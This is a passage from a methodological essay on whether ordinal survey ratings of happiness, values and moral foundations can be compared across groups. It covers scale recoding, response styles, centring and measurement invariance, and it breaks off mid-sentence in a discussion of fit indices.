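One of their cases is Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered families in public housing vouchers to move to less poor areas. Of the people who moved, 26.2% were "very happy" and 17.4% "not too happy", compared with 24.2% and 28.8% in the comparison group. Because the movers did better on both measures, no renumbering of the three answers that keeps their order can give them the lower mean. But the bell curves fitted to these answers have standard deviations of 0.63 for the movers and 0.79 for the comparison group.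 The curves cross among the very happiest people, and once $c$ exceeds 1.33 the comparison group has the higher mean.

Bond and Lang also ranked 57 countries by average happiness under different transformations. Ghana came first when the transformation stretched the upper end of the scale and third from last when it stretched the lower end, while Great Britain stayed between second and eighth. The correlation between the two most extreme rankings was only 0.156.

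Some of the transformations are hard to believe. To reverse the finding that American women became less happy relative to men after the 1970s, Bond and Lang needed a scale on which all "very happy" people lie between −0.02 and 0, while 5% of people lie below −250. The reversals also need different assumptions, because the housing result reverses if happiness has a long upper tail and the women's result reverses if it has a long lower tail. Bond and Lang acknowledge that researchers might settle some of these comparisons by agreeing on limits to the shape of the distribution.

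### Kaiser and Vendrik's reply

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, argue that researchers should distinguish renumbering the answers from reshaping the latent scale within each answer category. Renumbering can reverse an effect only if the effect has different signs at different cuts between low and high answers, which researchers can check in the survey data. Reshaping can reverse almost any effect, because bell curves have endless tails and two with different spreads always cross somewhere. If the groups' curves don't cross at any observed cut, they cross in a tail that the survey did not measure, and Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that depend on such a crossing "highly speculative".

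Bond and Lang had found this position appealing, but gave a counterexample. In some occupations, such as acting, most people earn very little while a few earn enough to make the average income high. If a survey sorted incomes into three broad bands, a smaller share of actors than of another occupation could be above each of the two cutoffs, yet actors could still have the higher average income. For happiness or moral conviction, nobody knows whether such extreme cases exist. Bond and Lang agree that the worry becomes less plausible as the number of answer categories grows.

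Kaiser and Vendrik extend the test at every cut from comparisons of two groups to regressions. They replace the rating with one yes-or-no variable for each cut, which records whether a person answered at or below that cut, and run the same regression on each variable. If the coefficient of, say, income has the same sign in every regression, no renumbering of the answers can reverse the effect of income.

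This improves on work by Schröder and Yitzhaki, who showed in 2017 that recoding can reverse regression coefficients. According to Kaiser and Vendrik, their condition applies only to regressions with one explanatory variable and no controls, and they give no systematic method for finding a recoding that reverses a coefficient. Their condition for comparing two groups required stochastic dominance on the latent scale. Kaiser and Vendrik trace this requirement to a mistake in the proof, which assumes that answers change smoothly with feelings, although they jump from one category to the next. For comparing average answers, dominance across the categories is enough.

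The two approaches can lead to different conclusions from the same data. As national income rose in the United States between 1973 and 2006, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell. With the answers numbered 1 to 3, average happiness fell slightly. Kaiser and Vendrik find that it rises if the gap between the lower two answers is more than 2.11 times the gap between the upper two, but the rise is not statistically significant even if the upper gap shrinks to zero. Bond and Lang's method produces a significant rise by allowing for changes within the categories.

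In a German panel survey with 557,999 observations and eleven answer categories, Kaiser and Vendrik found few effects that recoding could reverse. With a full set of controls, no recoding could reverse the effects of income, unemployment or marriage on life satisfaction. Without controls, recoding could reverse the effect of income, but only if it made each step on the scale about 24 times as wide as the one before.

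They also cite evidence that people treat the steps as roughly equal. In an experiment by Bernard van Praag, 361 people assigned numbers from 1 to 1,000 to five verbal labels. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.09 for "very bad", 0.20 for "bad", 0.47 for "not bad, not good", 0.67 for "good" and 0.87 for "very good". The steps between them are therefore about 0.11, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.20. The second step is more than twice as wide as the first, but this is far from a scale whose steps grow 24-fold.

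### Medians

An order-preserving recoding cannot reverse a ranking of medians. The median is the middle answer when a group's ratings are sorted, and such a recoding keeps them in the same order. In the worked example, the medians are 4 for group A and 5 for group B, so B has the higher median under every order-preserving numbering.

However, when a scale has only a few categories, two groups that differ considerably often have the same median. Chen and colleagues, in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019), therefore propose comparing medians on the latent scale. The mean and median of a bell curve are equal, so an ordered probit ranking of means is also a ranking of medians, and it remains one after any transformation. The conclusions of the nine happiness studies that Bond and Lang reversed therefore still hold as statements about the median person. Estimating latent medians without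 assuming a bell curve is much harder, and Chen and colleagues developed a new method for it.

A median is also a poor summary for a researcher who wants to know how far a moral view divides a population. In group B, 40% of people agree less than anyone in group A, but the group's median doesn't reflect this and would stay the same if those people answered 1 instead of 3.

### How uneven the steps have to be

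Knowing that some recoding reverses a result says little about whether to distrust it. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure how uneven the steps must be for a reversal and compare this with how people use scales. Their non-linearity cost is the standard deviation of the steps divided by the largest standard deviation possible on that scale:

$$C=\frac{\mathrm{SD}(g_1,\ldots,g_{K-1})}{\mathrm{maxSD}}.$$

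If the codes run from 1 to $K$, the maximum is $\sqrt{K-2}$. The cost is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale and the others are zero. A mixture of 90% equal spacing and 10% the most unequal spacing possible has a cost of 0.1.

The least uneven recoding that erases a difference between two averages has the cost

$$C^\ast=\frac{|D|}{(K-1)\sqrt{(K-2)\,V}},$$

where $D$ is the difference with the usual numbering and $V$ is the variance, across the cuts, of the differences in shares. The formula holds as long as the resulting codes stay in order. A large difference in averages is harder to erase, while a difference that varies a lot from cut to cut is easier to erase.

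In the worked example, $D$ is 0.2. The differences at the four cuts are 0, 0, −0.4 and 0.6, so $V$ is 0.1275 and $C^\ast$ is 0.08. The corresponding steps are 1.02, 1.02, 1.18 and 0.78, which give the codes 1, 2.02, 3.04, 4.22 and 5. $C^\ast$ is 0.11 for the groups with unequal spreads from the previous section and about 0.8 for the ratings of Trump and the state officials.

To find out how unevenly people space the answers on a rating scale, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then positioned a slider for each answer along a line to show how far apart they had taken the answers to be. The sliders started in random positions, and participants had to spend at least a minute on the task.

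Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average departure from equal spacing was 0.174, after corrections for sliders that people had not fully adjusted and for people who said they had meant to space them equally. About 36% wanted exactly equal steps, roughly another third departed from them by less than 0.2, and very few by more than 0.5. Education and ethnicity had small effects, and personal characteristics explained less than 6% of the variation.

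Arranging ten gaps on a screen is an unusual task, and people may not know how they used the scale. Randomly placed sliders would have an average cost of about 0.3, so careless answers could inflate the estimate. But other methods gave similar results. In one, Kaiser and Lepinteur told a random group to treat the steps as equal and compared its answers with those of a group given no such instruction, which gave a cost of 0.12. In another, people rated their own height and weight before reporting the actual figures, which gave about 0.14 for height and 0.17 to 0.24 for weight. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat costs up to about 0.2 as plausible.

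By this standard, the difference in the worked example is fragile. But the cost measures only how uneven the steps are, not which ones are wide. Van Praag's five labels have a cost of about 0.17, twice what the example requires, yet their last two steps are almost equal. If the groups had used those steps, B would still be ahead. A low $C^\ast$ shows that a modest distortion of the right shape could erase the result, but not that people distort the scale in that way.

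### Results from published research

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with 28,522 regression coefficients in total. About 60% of the coefficients could change sign under some recoding of the answers. When the recoding's departure from equal spacing was limited to the plausible range of 0.15 to 0.20 on their cost measure, the share fell to about 25%.

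Most of these coefficients belong to control variables that the papers did not report. The results that the papers discuss are more robust, and plausible recodings reversed the sign of almost none of those significant at the 5% level. Estimates from natural experiments and similar designs were also less likely to reverse sign than those for ordinary personal characteristics.

Renumbering the answers is more likely to change a result's statistical significance than its direction. Plausible recodings could make about 85% of the results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 non-significant at the 5% level. Of the results with p-values below 0.001, 95% stayed significant under any recoding. Plausible recodings also made about 30% of the originally non-significant results significant.

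Conclusions about the relative sizes of effects were the most sensitive to recoding. Nine of the studies estimated the effects of both unemployment and income on wellbeing, and economists use the ratio of the two to calculate how much extra income would make up for losing a job. Across these studies, the average ratio ranged from −2 to −5 under plausible recodings and from −1 to −10 under more extreme ones. In American survey data with more than 1.2 million observations, assuming equal steps, a person on the median income would need an extra $226,000 a year to offset unemployment. Allowing unequal steps at a cost of 0.2 gave a range from $186,000 to $312,000. No recoding could change the direction of either effect.

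Kaiser and Lepinteur found similar risks for other attitudes. They reproduced 23,104 coefficients from 16 papers in the top five economics journals. For trust, 58% of the coefficients could change sign under some recoding of the answers. The share was 56% for attitudes to risk, 44% for political preferences and 47% for a mixed group that included optimism and work morale. For wellbeing papers in the same journals, it was 41%.

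### Applying the test to moral ratings

The test at every cut works for any ordered answers, so researchers can apply it to moral questionnaires if they know how many people chose each answer. Published averages don't show whether, for instance, the 1.4-point gap in purity between Norwegians and moderate Americans holds at every cut or depends entirely on one.

For a score that combines several items with the same answer labels, researchers can add up the differences in shares across the items at each cut. The MFQ-30 uses degrees of relevance in one half and degrees of agreement in the other, and the steps within each set of labels could be uneven in different ways. A difference in a foundation's total therefore keeps its direction under every recoding only if the summed differences have that same direction at every cut in both halves.

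The results on wellbeing suggest that large, precisely estimated differences in moral ratings will usually keep their direction when the answers are renumbered. They offer less support for comparing the sizes of differences, which is how readers often use a value profile. Suppose two groups differ on care only in that an extra 20% of one group answers 5 instead of 4, and on purity only in that an extra 20% answers 3 instead of 2. With equal steps, both gaps are 0.2. If the step from 4 to 5 is twice as wide as the step from 2 to 3, the gap on care is twice the gap on purity. Any renumbering that keeps the answers in order leaves the same group higher on each value, but it can change which value divides the groups more.

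None of these studies measured the distances between answers on a moral questionnaire. The slider experiment used a life satisfaction scale with eleven numbered answers, whereas the MFQ-30 labels its answers in words, and the step from disagreeing to agreeing might be wider than the others. Van Praag's participants judged labels such as "good" and "bad" without any context, so their answers don't show how wide those steps are either. Researchers could repeat the slider task with moral statements, and Kaiser and Lepinteur call for evidence from more kinds of scales. Such a study would also have to allow for groups using the answers differently, because Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected the assumption that everyone uses the same thresholds.

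Comparisons with a language model can fail the test when the model gives the same answer every time, like group A in the worked example. Suppose the model always answers 4, while some people answer lower and others answer 5. The model is then ahead of the human group at one or more of the lower cuts and behind it at the top one, so some recoding can always reverse the order of their averages. How uneven the steps between answers would have to be depends on the human answers, so readers can work it out only if the study reports how many people chose each answer.

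## Response styles in human value surveys

Researchers who renumber the answers change how much each one counts, but they still assume that people chose them because of what the statements said. Response styles are habits of answering that affect ratings whatever the statements say, so the ratings reflect these habits as well as people's judgments.

### Acquiescence, extreme responding and midpoint responding

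Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Extreme responding is a preference for the end points of the scale, and midpoint responding is a preference for its middle. *Acquiescent and Socially Desirable Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Value Surveys* (He, Dominguez Espinosa and colleagues, 2014) also covers socially desirable responding, which means giving answers that other people will approve of. Unlike the other three styles, it depends on content, because it raises the ratings of admired values most.

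Suppose that without any response style, 20% of a group would answer 2 on a five-point item, 20% would answer 3 and 60% would answer 4. The table shows how each style would change the group's ratings.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response style | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 3.4 | 0.80 |
| Acquiescence: half the people in each category answer one higher | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 3.9 | 0.94 |
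| Extreme responding: every 2 becomes 1 and every 4 becomes 5 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% | 3.8 | 1.60 |
| Midpoint responding: half of the 2s and 4s become 3 | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 3.2 | 0.60 |

Acquiescence raises the mean of every item on which agreement counts as a high score. Extreme responding moves the mean away from the midpoint, so it raises the scores of popular values and lowers those of unpopular ones. It also doubles the standard deviation in this example, which could make the group look polarized. Midpoint responding has the opposite effects.

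Response styles change correlations when some people have them more strongly than others. Suppose people's judgments on two values have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $r$. Acquiescence then raises both of a person's ratings by the same amount, which varies between people with a standard deviation of $s$ and is unrelated to their judgments. The correlation between the ratings is

$$r'=\frac{r+s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

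If $s$ is 0.6, a true correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.49, and a true correlation of zero becomes 0.26. A true correlation of −0.30 becomes 0.04, so two values that people trade off against each other would seem unrelated.

Extreme responding can raise or lower the correlation between two values, depending on whether their ratings fall on the same side of the midpoint. Suppose 80% of people would rate care 4 and the rest would rate it 3, the same is true of fairness, and the two judgments are unrelated. If half the people always turn a 4 into a 5, the ratings correlate at 0.29. If most people instead reject fairness, answering 2 where they would have answered 4, and the same half also turn a 2 into a 1, the correlation is −0.29. Midpoint responding can have a larger effect. If half the people always answer 3 on both values and the rest give the original ratings, the correlation is 0.67.

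Scale use can also shift within minutes. Schoonees, Groenen and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Visual Priming on Rating Scale Usage*, randomly assigned 1,621 Dutch respondents to two groups. One group first looked at pictures of cylinders and judged how much of each was red, partly on a five-point scale. Both groups then rated 16 statements about innovativeness and materialism. The cylinder group chose category 1 in 19.6% of its answers, compared with 27.5% in the other group, and chose categories 3 and 4 more often. These changes raised the average rating by about 0.2, although the cylinders were unrelated to the statements. The effect was strongest on the first 10 to 15 statements. Schoonees and colleagues interpret it as a reduction in extreme responding, but the use of category 5 did not change.

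### Reverse-keyed items

On a reverse-keyed item, agreement indicates less of the value. Combined with an ordinary item, it allows researchers to separate a person's judgment from their tendency to agree. Suppose a person's judgment lies $v$ points above the midpoint of 3, and acquiescence adds $a$ points to every answer. Their answers to the ordinary item ($p$) and the reverse-keyed item ($q$) are

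$$p=3+v+a,\qquad q=3-v+a,$$

which gives

$$v=\frac{p-q}{2},\qquad a=\frac{p+q}{2}-3.$$

For example, three people might rate the statements "Compassion is a crucial virtue" and "Other people's suffering is no concern of mine" on a scale with a midpoint of 3. The first answers 4 and 2, which reflects a judgment one point above the midpoint and no acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content. The second answers 5 and 3, which reflects the same judgment with one point of acquiescence added to each answer. The third answers 4 and 4, which reflects acquiescence and no leaning either way on compassion. If the survey included only the first statement, the second person would seem the most compassionate, and the first and third would seem equally compassionate.

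Combining answers to two opposing statements doesn't correct for extreme responding. On a five-point scale, someone who answers 5 to one statement and 1 to its opposite gets a score two points above the midpoint, whether they feel strongly or just prefer the ends of the scale. The calculation also assumes that the statements are exact opposites and that the steps between answers are equal.

Neither the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* nor its successor, the MFQ-2, has any reverse-keyed items. The MFQ-2, introduced in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, has statements about both virtues and vices, such as rewarding merit and punishing cheaters, but agreeing with either kind raises the proportionality score. Its developers also replaced the agree–disagree labels with "describes me" labels because survey researchers had noted problems with the old ones, but respondents can still claim that every statement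 describes them.

The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items either. The GESIS scoring instructions invert every item alike, so the inversion does not create any. Every portrait describes someone who values something, and being like that person always raises a score. The University of Texas at Austin's *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* states that two shorter versions have no reverse scoring. The European Social Survey introduced a new 20-item version in its 2025–26 round. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, explain that it replaces two-sentence portraits with shorter, gender-neutral statements. All 20 begin "It is important to this person", so the revision did not add any reverse-keyed items.

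On these questionnaires, a person who cares deeply about everything can give the same answers as a person who tends to choose high numbers, so researchers cannot tell them apart from their answers alone.

MFQ-30 ratings can reflect something other than the five foundations. In samples totalling 464,229 people, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, found that a statistical model fitted much better once it allowed for the questionnaire's two formats, relevance ratings and agreement ratings. This could be because people use the two scales differently, or because judging whether a consideration is relevant is a different task from agreeing with a moral claim.

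### Centring and the argument for it

The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, so researchers who use it often centre the ratings by subtracting each person's own mean rating. Schwartz gave two reasons for this in a proposal, published by the European Social Survey (2023), for a values questionnaire. Some respondents rate most values as highly important, others use the middle of the scale, and others give high ratings to only a few. Behaviour also depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure how important each value is to a person relative to the others. For example, someone deciding whether to work late or visit a sick friend weighs achievement against benevolence.

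He and colleagues describe a stronger premise behind the method, which is that people can differ in which values they prefer but not in how many values they have. If so, differences in people's mean ratings can only reflect how they use the scale.

Schwartz's theory also arranges the ten values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. Power and achievement lie opposite universalism and benevolence. Someone who rates all ten values highly is claiming to prioritize conflicting goals, which makes a response style a more plausible explanation. The opposing portraits therefore partly serve the same purpose as reverse-keyed items. Moral foundations theory offers no such check, because a person can consistently care strongly about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

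The table shows what centring does to two people's ratings of four values.

| | Benevolence | Universalism | Achievement | Power | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Second person | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Either person, centred | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

After centring, the two people have identical scores. The original ratings fit two explanations. If the second person just uses high numbers sparingly, centring has corrected for that habit. But a 3 on the PVQ means "a little like me" and a 2 means "not like me". If the second person meant those words, they care less than the first person about all four values, and centring has erased that difference.

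Both people put benevolence above power, and the centred scores may be enough to predict which they would choose when the two conflict. The scores would be less useful for predicting how much either person gives to charity, if giving depends on how strongly people hold their values as well as on how they rank them.

Centring also treats the ratings as interval data, since it subtracts category numbers. If the answer 5 counted as 5.5, the first person's centred scores would be 0.75 above and below zero and would no longer match the second person's, which would stay at 0.5 above and below. Centring can make a comparison more sensitive to the numbering. Suppose one person rates benevolence 5 and power 4, while another rates them 3 and 1. The first has the higher raw rating for benevolence under any numbering that keeps the answers in order. With the usual numbers, however, their centred scores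 for benevolence are 0.5 and 1, so the second person scores higher. If the step from 4 to 5 is three times as wide as the others, the scores are 1.5 and 1, and the order reverses.

Centring, which subtracts each person's mean from their ratings, does not remove extreme responding. Ratings of 5, 5, 1, 1 and of 4, 4, 2, 2 have the same mean, so they still differ after centring. Dividing the centred ratings by each person's standard deviation would make them equal, but Schwartz advised against this because it multiplies the effect of random errors. Schwartz also assumed that differences in spread are real and show how sharply people distinguish between their values. The correction Schwartz described as the most common leaves the ratings unchanged and adds each person's mean to the analysis as a covariate. This in effect compares people with the same mean.

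Researchers also have to interpret centred scores differently from raw ones. If they subtract each person's mean across $k$ value scores, that person's centred scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value requires lower scores elsewhere. When the centred scores all have the same variance, their average correlation must be $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.11 for ten values and −0.33 for four. Centring itself therefore produces some negative correlations between values, so Schwartz recommends it only for some purposes. *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), a manual for the revised questionnaire, lists which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

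### What the discarded means contain

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, examined the mean ratings that centring discards. They used six samples, the largest being the European Social Survey's 2012 round. In each sample, people's mean ratings had a correlation of between 0.978 and 0.995 with the first principal component, the weighted sum of the value scores that captures the most variation between people. This component accounted for 34% of the variation in the value scores in the 2012 round, so centring removes a large part of that variation.

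Borg and Bardi suggest that part of the mean rating reflects "value-guidedness", the degree to which a person lives by values at all. They expected value-guided people to find more meaning in life and so report greater wellbeing. In the 2012 round, the mean rating correlated at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself, 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life, 0.21 with optimism, 0.17 with energy and 0.14 with good health. The correlations with religiosity, attending services and meeting friends were only 0.07 to 0.11.

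Centring changed many of the correlations between individual values and these answers.

| Value and survey answer | Raw ratings | Centred ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction and a sense of direction in life | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Benevolence and feeling positive about oneself | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Security and feeling positive about oneself | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Tradition and good health | −0.10 | −0.22 |
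| Tradition and religiosity | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Both columns can be correct because they measure different things. People who rate benevolence highly tend to feel more positive about themselves, but people who rate it highly compared with their other values do not. A report that "benevolent people are happier" would be true only of the first measure.

The wellbeing results are weaker evidence for value-guidedness than they appear. People also rated their own wellbeing, and the questions about optimism and feeling positive about oneself used agreement scales where agreeing meant greater wellbeing. Someone who tends to agree with statements would therefore score high on both values and wellbeing. This tendency, called acquiescence, is a less plausible explanation for answers to the sense-of-direction question, which ran from "not at all" to "completely", but a general preference for favourable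 answers could affect those too. Measures that don't depend on self-ratings, such as medical records, would provide a better test.

Other evidence suggests that a person's mean rating mostly reflects response style. Borg and Bardi cite a 2010 study of the Big Five personality traits among people with little formal education, in which the five expected traits emerged clearly only after the researchers corrected for each person's mean. In all six of Borg and Bardi's own samples, centred ratings also fitted Schwartz's circle better than raw ones when they forced the ten values onto a perfect circle. In the 2012 round, for example, the misfit was 0.101 with raw ratings and 0.045 with centred ones. But when the values could take any position on a flat map, the raw ratings fitted slightly better in all six samples.

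Borg and Bardi conclude that routinely discarding the means is premature, but they leave open whether researchers should centre.

### When centring helps and when it adds bias

The choice depends on two quantities. Suppose each rating is the strength of a value plus a personal shift $a$ that is the same for all $k$ values. The error in a raw score is then $a$. Centring removes $a$, but it also removes the person's true average across the values. If the goal is to measure how strongly people hold each value, centring gives the smaller average squared error when

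$$\mathrm{Var}(a)>\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k},$$

where the true values have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of $\rho$. The right-hand side is the variance of people's true averages. For ten values it is 0.10 if the values are uncorrelated and 0.37 if their correlation is 0.3. A shift with a variance of 0.25 therefore justifies centring in the first case but not in the second. If the goal is only to measure each value's importance relative to the others, centring is right in both.

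Rudnev (2020), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, reached similar conclusions by simulation. Centring tended to increase bias when the values were positively correlated with each other or with the common factor that affects all ratings. Uncentred scores were biased when the common factor varied a lot relative to the individual values, and when the values were negatively correlated. The published version (Rudnev, 2021) adds that when the data contained a common factor, centring gave more accurate scores unless the values were consistently and positively correlated.

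Researchers can't tell from real ratings which of these situations applies. In the European Social Survey's 2012 round, the average correlation between the ten raw value scores was 0.27. This figure could come from uncorrelated values plus a personal shift with a variance of 0.37, or from values that truly correlate at 0.27 with no shift. Centring reduces the error variance from 0.37 to 0.10 in the first case but raises it from zero to 0.34 in the second. Rudnev concludes that no general advice is possible and that researchers need a theory of what the common factor represents in their survey. Possible explanations include response style, social desirability and overall motivation, but none has proved to be the only one.

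The same difficulty arises with the MFQ. The Norwegians in the earlier example scored about 0.3 points higher than politically moderate Americans on average across the five foundations, so centring would reduce the purity gap from 1.4 points to about 1.1. This would remove any tendency of the Norwegians to choose higher numbers throughout, but also any real difference in overall moral concern.

### Differences between countries

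He and colleagues measured acquiescence in large international surveys on topics from family life to learning mathematics. They built nine measures, each covering 14 to 50 countries, and averaged them into one score per country. Six measures used statements worded in both directions. The other three counted how often people agreed, so they could also reflect real agreement with the statements.

People in poorer countries tended to agree more with survey statements. A country's acquiescence score correlated at −0.55 with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, and at −0.56 with its literacy rate. Acquiescence also correlated at 0.48 with socially desirable responding, which He and colleagues measured with a separate questionnaire.

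They then compared these scores with value ratings from 73 countries on the Schwartz Value Survey, an older questionnaire that asks directly how important each value is. At the country level, Schwartz treats hierarchy, the acceptance of unequal power, as the opposite of egalitarianism. Yet the raw ratings of both rose with acquiescence, with correlations of 0.51 for hierarchy and 0.64 for egalitarianism. This is hard to explain by real values alone, since countries that strongly endorse one should endorse the other less.

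He and his colleagues adjusted each country's scores for its overall mean, which is centring applied to countries instead of individuals. Acquiescence's correlation with egalitarianism fell to 0.04 and its correlation with hierarchy to 0.32, but its correlation with intellectual autonomy, which means valuing independent ideas, went from 0.04 to −0.46. Across seven value dimensions, the average share of variance explained by acquiescence fell from 18.9% to 10.5%, while the share explained by socially desirable responding rose from 10.0% to 13.9%.

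Acquiescence might still explain some of the remaining variance because it may itself reflect people's values. After the adjustment, it correlated at 0.41 with embeddedness, the value placed on tradition and one's place in the group. In a society that prizes fitting in, people may express that value by agreeing with an interviewer's statements. Peter Smith, a cross-cultural psychologist, has interpreted national differences in acquiescence as differences in collectivism. If he is right, correcting for them would remove part of what researchers want to measure.

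National wealth complicates both interpretations. In a separate analysis of value scores from five research traditions, acquiescence correlated significantly with 13 measures, but nine of these correlations lost significance once He and colleagues controlled for the Human Development Index. The correlation with embeddedness, for example, fell from 0.43 to 0.04. Correlations between countries cannot show whether wealth affects values and response styles separately or changes values that then affect how people answer.

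Comparing ratings with behaviour can help distinguish response style from real differences in attitude. In a 2004 study by Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen, described by He and colleagues, people in southern Europe were more acquiescent than people in western Europe and also reported liking products more and being more likely to buy them. Purchases showed no corresponding difference, which suggests that the higher ratings reflected response style. Value researchers could similarly compare benevolence ratings with records of donations or volunteering, although income and local institutions also affect those behaviours.

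## Respondents who place the answer categories differently

Even people without a response style can give different answers for the same judgment if their thresholds between answer categories differ. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with age. Asked to choose between "child", "young adult", "middle-aged" and "elderly", a 45-year-old in a country with low life expectancy might answer "elderly", while a 45-year-old in the United States might answer "middle-aged". Both answers are sincere, but someone comparing only the answers would conclude that the first person is older.

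Two people with the same moral judgment can give different ratings if their thresholds between answer categories differ. Suppose one person's thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and another's are all half a unit higher. If both have a judgment of 3.7, the first answers 4 and the second answers 3. Such anchoring differences between groups can't be detected from the ratings alone, because the share of a group that answers above a threshold depends only on the distance between the group's latent mean and that threshold. Raising all of a group's thresholds by half a unit therefore has exactly the same effect as lowering its latent mean by half a unit. To tell the two apart, researchers need information from outside the ratings.

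### Where anchoring differences and response styles overlap

An anchoring difference, unlike a response style, can be specific to one question and its labels. Someone might reserve "extremely relevant" for rare cases when thinking about purity but use it freely for cruelty. Anchoring differences and response styles overlap when a person's thresholds shift in the same way on every question. A person with low thresholds throughout gives the same answers as someone who tends to agree, and a person whose outer thresholds are close to the middle of the scale looks like an extreme responder.

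Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* that roughly three fifths of the variation in how people use rating scales is common to all questions. They call this part general scale use. Centring can remove a shift that affects all of a respondent's ratings, but not one that affects only their ratings of one value.

### The reference-group effect

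People often judge themselves against those around them, which is a common source of anchoring differences between countries. Suppose a person's judgment is $v$, the average in their country is $m$, and they discount that average by a fraction $w$ when they answer:

$$\text{rating}=3+v-wm.$$

The country's average rating is then $3+(1-w)m$. If two countries have true averages of 1 and 0 and $w$ is 0.75, their average ratings are 3.25 and 3.00, which is only a quarter of the true difference. Differences between people in the same country are unaffected because everyone there subtracts the same amount. A devout person in a very devout country may therefore report only average concern for purity. A questionnaire can work well within each country and still fail when used to compare countries.

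*Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) describes a case from the trials for the 2012 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Within countries, students who reported more confidence and motivation in mathematics did slightly better at it, but countries with higher average confidence and motivation did worse. In the formula, the order of the countries reverses only if $w$ is greater than 1, that is, if standards rise faster than achievement. Acquiescence, which is stronger in poorer countries, could also have contributed.

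King and colleagues cite a similar pattern in India, which the economist Amartya Sen pointed out. Kerala has the country's highest literacy and life expectancy, but also its highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, with poor medical and educational facilities, has one of the lowest rates.

### Three levels of measurement invariance

Psychologists usually check whether groups are comparable by testing for measurement invariance, the condition that a questionnaire relates to the latent variable in the same way in every group. The standard test models the average rating of item $j$ in group $g$ as

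$$E[Y_{jg}]=\nu_{jg}+\lambda_{jg}\,\mu_g,$$

where $\mu_g$ is the group's latent mean. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the rating rises when the latent variable rises by one unit, and the intercept $\nu$ is the expected rating when the latent variable is zero.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | Whether the values have the same structure |
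| Metric | Also the loadings | Correlations between a value and other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

Comparing group means requires scalar invariance because a difference in item intercepts shifts the observed means. If two groups have the same loading $\lambda$ on an item, their observed means differ by $(\nu_B-\nu_A)+\lambda(\mu_B-\mu_A)$, where $\nu$ is the intercept and $\mu$ is the latent mean. If a milder translation raises group B's intercept by 0.3 on one of the two portraits for a PVQ value, group B scores 0.15 higher on that value even if the latent means are equal.

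Scalar invariance is necessary for comparing group means, but groups can pass the test and still anchor the scale differently. If a group's item intercepts all rise in proportion to the items' loadings, the model fits equally well with unchanged intercepts and a higher latent mean. The test can therefore detect a threshold shift on some of a value's items, but not one that affects them all alike, as we would expect if a whole country reserved the top category for rare cases. The usual version of the test also treats the ratings as interval data.

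### Tests of the value questionnaires

*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* recounts that researchers using European Social Survey data from Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire had to merge some neighbouring pairs of the original ten values, leaving seven. They established metric but not scalar invariance for these seven. This supports comparing how strongly a value such as security correlates with other attitudes in different countries, but not ranking the countries by their average scores.

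Wording is one reason respondents place the answer categories differently. Rudnev (2013), in *Инвариантность измерения базовых ценностей по методике Шварца* ("Measurement invariance of basic values by Schwartz's method"), compared people in four countries who took the survey in Russian. Rudnev grouped the values into four broad categories and found only partial scalar invariance, which still allows latent means to be compared through the items that match. Full invariance failed because the countries had used different Russian translations of the questionnaire.

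Results for the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* are worse. In *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries*, Iurino and Saucier (2018) used the 20-item short form and had difficulty getting a five-foundation model to converge on a stable solution across such varied populations, which is a failure at the configural level. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* supports the five foundations with data from 30 societies, but the items' loadings differ between Western and non-Western cultures, so metric invariance does not hold. The two studies disagree about whether the five foundations are universal, but neither establishes the scalar invariance needed to compare averages.

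Comparisons between men and women within a single country can fail too. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a Dutch translation of the short form to 1,496 students. The answers did not fit the five-foundation model, and even metric invariance between men and women did not hold.

Researchers commonly judge how well such models fit by two measures. The RMSEA measures misfit, and values below about 0.06 or 0.08 count as good. The CFI compares the model with a baseline in which no items are correlated, and should exceed 0.90 or 0.95. Studies of the moral foundations often report a CFI below these limits, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two measures are linked:

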